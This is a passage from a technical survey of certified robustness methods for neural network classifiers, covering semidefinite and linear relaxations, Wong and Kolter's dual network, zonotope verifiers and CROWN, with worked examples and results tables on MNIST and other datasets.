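Moving the centre to (−3, 0) in the two-unit example shows the benefit. Both hidden units stay inactive within a Euclidean distance of 1 of it, so the margin's local slope is zero. The product of the ℓ2 norms is √2 × √2 = 2 wherever the centre is.

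Finding the maximum slope over a ball is hard in general. Hein and Andriushchenko bound it for one hidden layer and the ℓ2 norm. They need an activation whose slope changes continuously and never decreases, so they replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. In a ball of radius R around x₀, the input to a hidden unit with weight vector u stays between u·x₀ − R‖u‖ and u·x₀ + R‖u‖, which also gives the range of the activation's slope there. The squared length of the gradient difference is a sum over all pairs of hidden units, where each term is a fixed coefficient times the slopes of the two units. Using the largest slopes where the coefficient is positive and the smallest where it is negative gives an upper bound on this sum.

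The network had 1,024 hidden units, so this sum has about a million terms. The technique would work for more layers in principle, but it would have to treat almost every path through the network separately, and each added layer multiplies the number of paths.

On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the local certificates were on average between 1.4 and almost 8 times larger than those from a global constant, depending on the data and the training method. These networks had only one hidden layer, and Hein and Andriushchenko conclude that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

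During training, they penalised the squared gradient differences at the training images as a surrogate for the local bound. This took less computation than minimising the bound itself, which would have required bounding the slopes over a ball around every training image, for every pair of classes. The penalty improved the certificates they computed afterwards, but it is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because it ignores the rest of the ball. A network's gradients can be small at an image and large very close to it, a pattern that had already undermined several defences.

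### From slopes to signs

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, published in January of that year, found a bound on the slope that was cheap enough to train on directly. Their certificate is for ℓ∞ balls. Along the straight line from x₀ to any point in the ball, the margin can fall by at most

ε · max ‖∇margin(x)‖₁, over all x in the ball

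The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute slopes, because an attacker can move every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin.

For a network with one hidden layer, the margin is v·σ(Wx) plus a constant, where W holds the first layer's weights, σ is the activation, and v is the correct class's output weights minus the rival's. Its gradient is Wᵀ diag(v) s, where s lists the slopes of the hidden units. For a ReLU, each slope is 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let s take any values between 0 and 1, whether or not an input in the ball could produce them. They also write the ℓ1 norm as a maximum over a second list t, with one entry between −1 and 1 for each pixel. The bound becomes

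ε · max tᵀWᵀ diag(v) s, with every sᵢ in [0, 1] and every tⱼ in [−1, 1]

The maximum always occurs at extreme values, so finding it means choosing on or off for each hidden unit and up or down for each pixel. In the two-unit example, the expression reduces to |s₁ + s₂| + |s₁ − s₂|, which is at most 2, the true maximum fall. But for 784 pixels and 500 hidden units there are 2¹²⁸⁴ combinations, and the problem closely resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two.

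The idea behind a well-known approximation for MAXCUT also works here. Once s is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the number 1 and all the entries of t and s form a vector y of length D. The expression contains only products of two entries of y, so it is a linear function of the matrix P = yyᵀ, which holds all such products. P is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), has no diagonal entry above 1, and has rank one. The rank condition makes the problem hard. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

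Geometrically, the relaxation replaces each sign with an arrow of length at most 1 and each product with a dot product. With r₁ and r₂ as the rescaled slopes, the two-unit example maximises

t₁ + ½t₁(r₁ + r₂) + ½t₂(r₁ − r₂)

If r₁ and r₂ are signs, one of the brackets is zero and the maximum is 2. If they are arrows at right angles, both brackets have length √2 and the maximum rises to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The lower bound on the margin is then C − 2.41, which certifies both versions, although only by 0.09 when C = 2.5.

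### Training on the largest eigenvalue

Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would still be slow. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this by using the dual, a minimisation problem whose every candidate solution gives a valid upper bound. Let M be the matrix of coefficients, so that the program maximises a quarter of ⟨M, P⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. For any list of numbers c,

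⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + the sum of the positive cᵢ

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. The inequality holds because the diagonal of P adds up to at most D, which limits the contribution of M − diag(c), and because each diagonal entry lies between 0 and 1, which limits the contribution of diag(c). Training adjusts c along with the network's weights. It needs only the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and fast iterative methods can find these without computing the rest.

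M depends on the weights but not on the image, so one calculation per pair of classes covers the whole training set. Ten classes make 45 pairs. Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the work further by picking one class at random at each step and updating only its nine pairs.

They trained a fully connected MNIST network with 500 hidden units. It misclassified 4.2% of ordinary test images, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. A strong attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), raised it to about 15%. They also trained networks of the same size with penalties on the norms of the weight matrices. PGD raised the error of those networks above the certified limit of 35% for the first network.

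Certifying a network trained in some other way requires solving the semidefinite programs in full, which took about 10 minutes for each pair of classes and 8 hours in total. Each image then requires only a comparison of its margins with the bounds. However, the bounds were too loose to be useful on such networks. For example, one network trained against PGD had an attack error of only 11%, but the certificate guaranteed almost nothing about its robustness.

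The method is limited to one hidden layer because, with two, the gradient contains the slopes of both layers multiplied together. Including t, each term is then a product of three unknowns, which a matrix of pairwise products cannot represent. The hidden layer does not have to be fully connected, because a convolution can also be written as a matrix, but M would grow with the larger number of hidden units. The activation can be any function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the sigmoid.

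Widening the hidden layer beyond 500 units did little to improve accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap between their network and the best adversarially trained ones to its lack of layers. Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation, which allows more layers, had already brought the guaranteed error down to 5.8% with a convolutional network.

### A semidefinite relaxation for any depth

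In November 2018 the same group removed the depth limit by relaxing the ReLU itself instead of the gradient. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that z = max(0, x) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z(z − x) = 0

The third condition forces z to equal either 0 or x, and the first two make it the larger one. Each condition contains at most a product of two variables, however many layers the network has. The method can therefore collect the number 1, every input and every hidden activation in one list, form the matrix of all their pairwise products, and drop the rank condition as before.

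The method also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each input and for each activation that feeds a later layer. It expresses these bounds as the constraint x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Interval arithmetic supplies the bounds for the hidden layers, and without them certification failed for more than 90% of images.

The semidefinite relaxation is tighter than a linear one because it links the units to each other. The linear relaxation in Planet limits each ReLU separately. In the two-unit example, it allows a₁ and a₂ both to be 1.5 at the point (1, 0), where their true values are 1, so its maximum for their sum is 3. The semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2 again, because the arrows for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ depend on each other. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same pair of units to illustrate the difference. For a single ReLU the linear relaxation is tighter, but the advantage of the semidefinite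 one grows with the number of units. For random weights of +1 and −1, with n inputs and n hidden units, the linear bound grows in proportion to n² and the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n√n.

The November certificate depends on where the ball is, unlike the January one. When the ball in the two-unit example is centred at (3, 0), both units are always active and the sum a₁ + a₂ can rise by exactly 2. The January bound remains 2.41, while the November bound drops to 2.12.

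Raghunathan and colleagues tested it on three MNIST networks, none of them trained for this relaxation. Two had one hidden layer of 500 units, and the third had three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify at ε = 0.1, with the PGD error for comparison.

| Method | Trained on the January certificate | Trained on the linear relaxation | Trained against PGD, three hidden layers |
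|---|---|---|---|
| January certificate | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Linear relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| November relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The older certificates work only on networks trained to suit them. The linear relaxation is exact for stable ReLUs, but about 75% of the hidden units in the first network were unstable on a typical image, compared with 20% in the second. On the third network, the linear relaxation also used rough bounds from interval arithmetic, so its 100% is not the best it could do. Many of the images that the November relaxation failed to certify may really be vulnerable, since their average margin after the PGD attack was 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified images.

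The method also handles ℓ2 balls, because their definition is quadratic. But the three conditions describe only the ReLU, so the method, unlike the January certificate, does not allow other activations.

### The price of all those pairs

The matrix has a row and a column for every input and every hidden unit. The network with three hidden layers needs 1,135 rows and about 1.3 million entries. The small convolutional network described earlier, with 4,804 hidden units, would need 5,589 rows and 31 million entries. For ImageNet, the 150,528 inputs alone would require nearly 23 billion entries, or about 180 gigabytes.

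Running time grows even faster than memory use, because standard operations such as factorising a matrix take time proportional to the cube of its side. Each semidefinite program took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for a linear program. If running time grew at this cubic rate, the small convolutional network would need about two days per program. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that off-the-shelf solvers could not handle convolutional networks.

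The bound now depends on the image, so each image needs a separate program for every rival class. The training run of six million calls described earlier would take about 285 years, even with one rival class per image. The November relaxation was therefore a method for verifying finished networks, while the January certificate could also be used to train them.

The semidefinite relaxation also becomes less accurate with depth. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied the modified problem of finding the nearest input whose hidden activations lie within a set distance of a target. Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild conditions, but it is usually loose for several layers. In tests on a convolutional network with the same layers as the small one above, the relaxation was exact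 in every case for the first layer alone and in no case for two or more layers.

The result does not extend to the margin itself. In the two-unit example, which has only one hidden layer, the relaxation gives 2.41 instead of 2. Storing two numbers per unit instead of the full matrix allowed Zhang to run the convolutional tests, which took 15 to 60 minutes each. This shortcut finds a provably optimal solution only when the relaxation is exact, so it does not make the method practical for deeper networks.

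Later researchers reduced the time and memory needed in other ways. Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, mention a 2020 solver that needs less memory, and SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method that adds semidefinite constraints to a much faster kind of verifier. Because a certificate from any valid method is enough, their own method tries the linear relaxation first and runs the more computationally demanding method only on the images left uncertified.

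They tested this on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units, again one trained on the January certificate and one on the linear relaxation. At ε = 0.1, the November relaxation alone certified 88% of images on both networks and took an average of 329 minutes per image. The cascade certified the same share but averaged 191 minutes on the first network and 59 on the second. These savings of 42% and 82% match the shares of images that the linear relaxation certified, because its running time is negligible. The 42% figure is doubtful, however, because Raghunathan and colleagues had found that a linear relaxation certified only 3% of images on a network with the same description.

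At ε = 0.25, the cascade certified 36% of images on the first network, compared with 22% for the semidefinite method alone and 14% for the linear method alone. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge on difficult images, some of which the linear method can certify. They also found that leaving out some of the semidefinite constraints cut the time at ε = 0.1 from 329 minutes to 152 without losing any certificates. Their fastest version combines this with the cascade and still takes 111 minutes per image on the first network and 35 on the second.

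## A linear relaxation for deep sequential networks, November 2017

The January 2018 certificate was fast enough to use in training but covered only networks with one hidden layer. Wong and Kolter had already published a method in November 2017 that bounds the margin of a ReLU network of any depth. It uses little more than matrix multiplications, so it is also fast enough for training. The method starts from the linear relaxation that Ehlers introduced in May 2017 to speed up an exact solver. Wong and Kolter dropped the exact search and found a way to bound the relaxation's optimal value without running a solver.

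### The triangle

Suppose the input ẑ to a ReLU stays between ℓ and u over the whole perturbation ball, and let z be the output. A stable unit is linear on this interval, so it needs no relaxation. For an unstable unit, the possible pairs (ẑ, z) form a bent line that is flat from (ℓ, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u).

Linear inequalities can describe only convex sets, which contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. The smallest convex set that contains the bent line is the triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities define it:

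z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, −uẑ + (u − ℓ)z ≤ −uℓ

The third constraint requires z to lie on or below the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). The triangle is least accurate at ẑ = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to u|ℓ|/(u + |ℓ|). For ℓ = −2 and u = 2, the maximum error is 1. For ℓ = −0.2 and u = 2, it is only about 0.18, so a unit that is almost stable adds little error.

With a triangle in place of each unstable ReLU, the minimisation becomes a linear program:

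minimise c·ẑₖ, subject to

x₀ − ε ≤ z₁ ≤ x₀ + ε for every input

ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ for every layer

zᵢ = ẑᵢ for stably active units, zᵢ = 0 for stably inactive units, and the three inequalities above for unstable ones

Wong and Kolter use the term "adversarial polytope" for the set of outputs that the real network can produce from inputs in the ball. This set is usually not convex, so the linear program minimises the margin over a convex set that contains it.

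In the two-unit example, both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2. The third inequality becomes −2(x₁ + x₂) + 4a₁ ≤ 4 for the first unit and −2(x₁ − x₂) + 4a₂ ≤ 4 for the second. Dividing each by 4 and adding them gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The relaxation can reach 3, so the lower bound on the margin is C − 3. For C = 3.5 the bound is 0.5, which certifies the network. For C = 2.5 it is −0.5, so the network is not certified, even though this version is also robust.

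### From a linear program to a backward pass

Solving these programs during training would be far too slow. The relaxation also needs ℓ and u for every ReLU, and only the first hidden layer has a simple exact formula for them. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, described earlier, has 4,804 hidden units, of which 1,668 lie beyond that layer. Finding the tightest ranges the relaxation allows would take two linear programs for each of these 1,668 units, or 3,336 per image, in addition to the nine programs for the rival classes.

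The bound a₁ + a₂ ≤ 3 was found without a solver, by multiplying two of the program's inequalities by ¼ and x₁ ≤ 1 by 1, then adding the results. Adding true inequalities with non-negative multipliers always gives another true inequality, so any such multipliers that make the unknowns cancel prove some bound. They are a feasible solution of the dual program, and an optimal solution gives the best bound. For a linear program, this best bound equals the minimum of the original. A certificate only needs a bound good enough to show that the margin is positive, even if it isn't the best one.

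Wong and Kolter worked out the dual of the relaxed network and found that its constraints fix almost all the multipliers, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. The only free choice is a number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU. With the choice they made for α, the calculation is

νₖ = −c

ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁, for i = k − 1, …, 1

νᵢ = Dᵢν̂ᵢ, for i = k − 1, …, 2

Here Wᵢᵀ is the transpose of Wᵢ, and Dᵢ multiplies each unit's entry by 0 if the unit is stably inactive, by 1 if stably active, and by u/(u − ℓ) if unstable. Each entry of ν̂ᵢ is the rate at which the relaxed margin falls as one ReLU's output rises, and νᵢ holds the corresponding rates for the ReLUs' inputs.

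This is nearly the same as backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients. Backpropagation also multiplies by the transposed weights at each layer, and it multiplies each ReLU's entry by 0 or 1 according to the unit's state at x₀. The only change is that an unstable ReLU gets a fraction in between. Wong and Kolter call the result the dual network, and its outputs give the bound

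J = −(ν₂·b₁ + … + νₖ·bₖ₋₁) − ν̂₁·x₀ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ·max(0, ν)

where the sum runs over all unstable ReLUs. The first two terms give the value of a linear approximation to the margin at x₀. The third is the most that an attacker can take away from this approximation by moving every input by ε. The last, which is never positive because ℓ is negative, allows for the height of the triangles. If all the ReLUs are stable, the last term vanishes and J is the exact minimum for a linear function given in the first section.

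For the two-unit example, the pass takes three steps:

1. The margin falls at rate 1 as either hidden unit rises, so the hidden layer's entries of ν̂ are (1, 1).
2. Both units are unstable with u/(u − ℓ) = ½, which reduces the entries to (½, ½).
3. Multiplying by the transposed first-layer weights gives (½ + ½, ½ − ½) = (1, 0) at the input.

The inputs at the centre and the first layer's biases are all zero. The constant C is a bias in the output layer, the ℓ1 norm of (1, 0) is 1, and each unit contributes −2 × ½ = −1 to the last term. So J = C − 1 − 2 = C − 3, which matches the linear program exactly.

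### What the fixed slope gives up

The match is not guaranteed. The proof uses the upper edge of the triangle when a rise in a unit's output would lower the margin, as in this example. If a fall would lower the margin, the proof uses a lower bound on the output instead, and any bound z ≥ αẑ with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − ℓ), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge.

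This can be a poor choice for an individual unit. Suppose the margin were C + a₁. Its true minimum over the square is C, because a₁ is never negative. Both the linear program and α = 0 give that answer. With α = ½, the only lower bound available for a₁ is ½(x₁ + x₂), which can be as low as −1, so the bound on the margin falls to C − 1.

In return, Dᵢ no longer depends on the signs of the entries of ν̂ᵢ. Each layer of the dual network then becomes a plain matrix multiplication, and the method can reuse its intermediate results for every class and every hidden unit. Weng and colleagues chose the same slopes in April 2018, for computational efficiency. Their derivation builds linear upper and lower bounds layer by layer, without a dual program, but leads to the same procedure for computing the ranges. Optimising α would tighten J, but never beyond the linear program's optimal value. *A Convex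 Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) examines this limit for a family of such methods.

### Finding the ranges in order

The dual network can also supply the ranges it depends on. For the first hidden layer, the inputs to the ReLUs are linear functions of the image, so their exact ranges are

W₁x₀ + b₁ ± ε × (the sum of the absolute weights in each row of W₁)

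For a unit in a later layer, Wong and Kolter cut the network off at that layer and treat the unit's input as the output. Finding the lowest value this input can take is then a problem of the same form as the original, with c replaced by a vector that picks out the unit. Using the negative of that vector gives the highest value. Each calculation needs only the ranges of the earlier layers, so the method computes the ranges for the first hidden layer, uses them to set D₂, computes the ranges for the second hidden layer, and continues layer by layer to the margin.

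Suppose the two-unit example had another layer with a unit ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 3.5). Interval arithmetic bounds a₁ and a₂ separately, each by 2, so the new unit's input could be as high as 0.5 and the unit would count as unstable. The dual network bounds a₁ + a₂ by 3, so the input is at most −0.5. The unit is then stably inactive and adds no error. Loose ranges matter more in deep networks because an overly wide range makes a larger triangle, which widens the ranges in the next layer.

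### Training on the bound

The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, which for an image with correct class y can be written in terms of the margins over the rival classes:

loss = log(1 + the sum of exp(−margin over j), for all j ≠ y)

The loss rises whenever a margin falls, so replacing the margin over each rival class j with its lower bound Jⱼ gives an upper bound on the loss for every input in the ball. This holds even if the worst input differs from one rival class to another. Wong and Kolter train the network to minimise this upper bound, averaged over the training images.

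With C = 3.5 in the two-unit example, the bound J = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47, while the true worst margin of 1.5 gives 0.20. Training on the larger loss is still useful, because either a larger margin or a tighter relaxation lowers it. Making more ReLUs stable is one way to tighten the relaxation.

The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, absolute values and maxima, which ordinary deep learning software can differentiate automatically. The programmer passes the negated bounds to the loss function in place of the network's scores. The gradients flow through the ranges as well as the final bound.

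A tutorial by Locus Lab (2019) demonstrates the effect on 12 points in a plane, each belonging to one of two classes and surrounded by a small square of allowed changes. After ordinary training, a network with 100 hidden units classified all 12 correctly. Solving the linear program for each point certified eight of them. Three of the other four squares crossed the boundary between the classes, so no valid method could have certified them. The fourth lay entirely on the correct side and failed only because the relaxation was too loose. Training the same kind of network on the dual bound produced certificates for all 12 points. The dual bound is never tighter than the linear program, so the improvement came from the change in the network.

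### Why the cost grows quadratically

Bounding a single margin takes one backward pass, which requires little more computation than a gradient. Most of the computation goes into the ranges, because the method needs an upper and a lower limit for every hidden unit, and each limit requires its own ‖ν̂₁‖₁ and sum over unstable ReLUs.

Because the dual network is linear, the method can do this computation forward from the input. It starts one vector for each input, with a 1 for that input and 0 elsewhere, and carries the vectors through the weights and the matrices Dᵢ. At each layer, the vectors give the effect of each input on each unit, and the method sums the absolute values of these effects to get ‖ν̂₁‖₁ for every unit at once. It also starts a vector at each unstable ReLU to find that ReLU's effect on every later unit.

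Wong and colleagues explain that the biases take much less computation because their terms are simple sums, so one vector can hold all of a layer's biases together. The other two terms take an absolute value or a maximum for each entry before adding, so the entries have to stay separate. For instance, two inputs with effects of +1 and −1 contribute 2 to the ℓ1 norm, but adding the effects first would give 0.

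The MNIST network has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 units. If every ReLU is unstable, the method needs 784 + 4,804 = 5,588 vectors for each image. The next table shows how many numbers these vectors hold at each layer.

| Layer | Units | Vectors reaching it, at most | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3,136 | 784 | 2.46 million |
| Second convolution | 1,568 | 3,920 | 6.15 million |
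| Fully connected | 100 | 5,488 | 0.55 million |
| Output | 10 | 5,588 | 0.06 million |

The total is about 9.2 million numbers per image, compared with fewer than 5,000 for an ordinary forward pass. At four bytes each, the 9.2 million numbers take up 37 megabytes, so a batch of 50 images needs 1.8 gigabytes. Training takes more because the software must also store intermediate results for the gradients.

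Doubling the number of units in every layer roughly doubles the number of vectors and doubles the length of each one, so memory use grows about fourfold. Running time grows at the same rate as long as each unit takes a fixed number of inputs from the previous layer, as when a convolutional network is given a larger image. In the worst case, memory use and running time are therefore quadratic in the number of hidden units, so a network with ten times as many would need about 100 times the memory.

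When Wong and colleagues tested the exact calculation on a single convolutional layer, it ran out of memory on one Titan X graphics card at roughly 50,000 hidden units, even with one image at a time. A table with a row and a column for each of 50,000 units would take 10 of the card's 12 gigabytes. In May 2018 they avoided the quadratic scaling in training by estimating the sums with random projections.

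The number of vectors falls further below the worst case as training makes more ReLUs stable. On Wong and Kolter's trained MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image, which would reduce the number of vectors from 5,588 to about 905. Most of those 905 start at the input pixels, so making more ReLUs stable would save little on this network.

Wong and Kolter took five hours to train a network for 100 passes over the MNIST training images on one Titan X. That is an average of 3 milliseconds per image in each pass, more than 1,000 times faster than the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues. Training still took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training of the same network, which suggests that an ordinary pass would have taken about 0.2 to 2 seconds instead of 3 minutes.

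### Results on four datasets

Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST), HAR (smartphone sensor readings labelled by the wearer's activity) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). For each dataset, they compared a network trained on the bound with one trained in the ordinary way.

| Data and ε | Training | Ordinary error | Error under PGD attack | Robust error |
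|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

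The SVHN robust error of 40.67% comes from Wong and Kolter's results table; their text has 42.09%.

On the ordinary networks, the method certified no images on three of the four datasets. The looseness of the bound explains only part of this, since PGD attacks succeeded on most of the images. On the certified networks, the bound on robust error was much closer to the error under attack. For the MNIST network, the gap was 1.71 percentage points. The exact robust error was 4.38%, so the relaxation accounted for 1.44 points of the gap and the weakness of the attack for 0.27.

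When Wong and colleagues retrained the same MNIST architecture with the exact bound, the method's robust error fell from 5.82% to 4.48%, with an ordinary error of 1.26%.

Robust training raised the error on unaltered inputs, especially on Fashion-MNIST, where it more than doubled. Wong and colleagues attribute part of this increase to the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁. It penalizes the weights, and in their experience it was often strong enough to set many weights and whole convolutional filters to zero. A network trained this way may therefore use much less than its full capacity.

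A deployed classifier can also use the certificates to detect attacks. If an attacker changes an image's predicted class by moving the image at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered image and has a different predicted class, so the altered image cannot have a certificate. A system that flags every input without a certificate will therefore catch all such attacks, but it will also flag some harmless inputs. For the MNIST network, it would flag at most 5.82% of unaltered test images, because the rest have certificates.

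### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a strictly sequential network, in which each layer's output appears in only one later equation. This lets the dual split into separate pieces that link neighbouring layers. With a skip connection, the same output appears in two or more equations. Wong and colleagues note that the pieces are then no longer independent, so the original derivation does not apply.

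The layers must also alternate between linear operations and ReLUs. The triangle applies only to the ReLU, so another activation function would need its own relaxation and its own formula for passing ν backwards. According to Wong and colleagues, the earlier framework would have to analyse two nonlinear operations in a row, such as max pooling followed by a ReLU, as a single joint activation.

Wong and Kolter designed their image classifiers around these restrictions. Convolutional networks of the time often used max pooling to reduce the height and width of the image between layers. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network instead moves each convolutional filter two pixels at a time (a stride of two), which shrinks the image with a linear operation that the dual network can handle.

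## Verifiers of 2018 and the layers each could handle

In the spring of 2018, three other groups published methods that, like Wong and Kolter's, bound a trained network's outputs without searching through its ReLU states. The methods used different mathematics and handled different layers, but their bounds for ReLU networks turned out to be closely related.

### Boxes and zonotopes

AI2, which Gehr and colleagues presented in May 2018, uses abstract interpretation, a technique for analyzing computer programs. It encloses the whole perturbation ball in a simple shape and passes that shape through the network's layers. Each kind of layer has a rule that turns a shape containing all the layer's possible inputs into one containing all its possible outputs. AI2 has rules for fully connected layers, convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling.

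The simplest shape is a box, which stores a separate lower and upper limit for each unit. This is interval arithmetic, and it loses all information about how the units depend on each other. In the two-unit example, the box allows a₁ and a₂ to reach 2 at the same time, so the lower bound on the margin is C − 4.

A zonotope keeps some of those dependencies. It writes the value of every unit as

value = g₀ + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

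where the g's are known numbers and each e is an unknown between −1 and 1. Different units have different g's but share the same unknowns. Linear layers only add and scale these expressions, so they introduce no error. For an unstable ReLU whose input ẑ lies between ℓ and u, the output lies between the parallel lines λẑ and λ(ẑ − ℓ), where λ = u/(u − ℓ). The zonotope covers the strip between the lines by adding one new unknown:

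z = λẑ + ½λ|ℓ|(1 + e_new)

In the two-unit example the inputs are x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, and both units have ℓ = −2, u = 2 and λ = ½. The ReLU step gives

a₁ = ½(e₁ + e₂) + ½(1 + e₃)

a₂ = ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½(1 + e₄)

a₁ + a₂ = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄ ≤ 3

The unknown e₂ cancels, which could not happen with boxes. The bound on the margin is C − 3, the same as Wong and Kolter's. A drawback of the strip is that it allows a₁ to fall to −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

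This ReLU rule comes from DeepZ, a successor to AI2 from later in 2018. Salman, Yang and colleagues note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that AI2's rule was looser and that DeepZ performed much better. Each unstable ReLU adds an unknown, so a zonotope for the MNIST network of the previous section could need 5,588 unknowns, as many as the vectors in Wong and Kolter's calculation. Its memory use grows in the same way.

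### A multiplier for every equation

Dvijotham and colleagues keep the activation functions exact and relax the equations between the layers, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation. They maximise the violation of the property, which for robustness is a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. If the true maximum is negative, the network is robust. The relaxed problem allows values that break the network's equations, but each break changes the objective by the size of the break times a number called a multiplier. A real run of the network breaks no equations, so its objective stays the same. The relaxed maximum is therefore at least as large as the true one, whatever the multipliers are.

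Once the equations are relaxed, each unit becomes a separate problem with one variable. For a unit with activation h and multipliers μ and λ, the method maximises μz − λh(z) for z between ℓ and u. With a ReLU, it compares the values at ℓ, 0 and u. With a sigmoid or tanh, the maximum lies at an end of the range or where the slope of h equals μ/λ, and a formula gives those points. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest a fine grid for other functions, but a grid gives a strict proof only if the bound allows for the gaps between its points.

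The two-unit example needs one multiplier for each hidden unit, and by symmetry both can have the same value μ ≥ 0. Each unit then contributes the larger of 2μ and 2 − 2μ, and the inputs contribute the maximum of 2μx₁, which is 2μ. The upper bound on a₁ + a₂ is the sum of these three contributions:

| μ | From the two units | From the inputs | Bound on a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
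| ¼ | 3 | ½ | 3½ |
| ½ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Every row is a valid bound. The method improves the multipliers in small steps, much as training improves weights, and the user can stop it at any time and keep the best bound so far. For C = 3.5, the user could stop as soon as the bound dropped below 3.5. The best bound the method can reach here is 3, the same as the linear program's, and Dvijotham and colleagues prove that these two bounds are equal for every ReLU network.

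The set of allowed inputs can be a ball or any other bounded set over which a linear function is easy to maximise, such as all images that differ from the original in at most k pixels, each by at most ε.

Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to 300 seconds to check an image against each rival class, or up to 45 minutes for an image with nine rivals. On image classifiers with sigmoid and tanh activations, the guaranteed error was close to the error under attack for changes of up to two brightness steps. Raghunathan and colleagues' January certificate gave useful bounds only on the smallest of these networks, which had 20 hidden units. Dvijotham and colleagues also report what they believe were the first non-trivial bounds for CIFAR-10, on adversarially trained networks whose quality they call "rather poor".

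### Carrying straight lines backwards

Fast-Lin, the April 2018 method of Weng and colleagues, bounds each ReLU by one straight line from above and one from below. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extended it that November to a method called CROWN, which accepts any activation σ that has such lines:

α_L·ẑ + β_L ≤ σ(ẑ) ≤ α_U·ẑ + β_U, for every ẑ between ℓ and u

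The calculation starts at the output and works back to the image. Suppose it has already shown that the margin is at least Aᵢzᵢ + dᵢ, where Aᵢ is a row with one coefficient for each unit in layer i. If a unit's coefficient is positive, putting the lower line in place of its output gives a valid lower bound on the margin. If the coefficient is negative, the upper line does. With the chosen slopes on the diagonal of a matrix Sᵢ and the chosen intercepts in a vector tᵢ, the recursion is

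Aₖ₋₁ = cᵀWₖ₋₁ and dₖ₋₁ = c·bₖ₋₁

Aᵢ₋₁ = AᵢSᵢWᵢ₋₁, for i = k − 1, …, 2

dᵢ₋₁ = dᵢ + Aᵢ(Sᵢbᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ), for i = k − 1, …, 2

At the end, the margin is at least A₁x + d₁ for every x in the ball. The minimum of this linear function is

A₁x₀ + d₁ − ε‖A₁‖

where the norm of A₁ depends on the shape of the ball. It is the sum of the absolute entries for an ℓ∞ ball, the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball, and the largest absolute entry for an ℓ1 ball. Round balls therefore need no special solver. In the two-unit example with a disc of radius 1 in place of the square, each hidden unit's input ranges only from −√2 to √2. The recursion gives A₁ = (−1, 0) and d₁ = C − √2, so the bound is C − √2 − 1, or about C − 2.41. The true minimum is C − 2.

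Fast-Lin uses the slope u/(u − ℓ) for both lines, as Wong and Kolter do. Weng and colleagues ran it on a single processor core for 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen rival class. They searched for the largest ℓ∞ radius it could certify and compared this with the smallest adversarial change that an attack found:

| Fully connected network | Certified radius | Radius of attack | Ratio | Seconds per image |
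|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4 | 0.16 |
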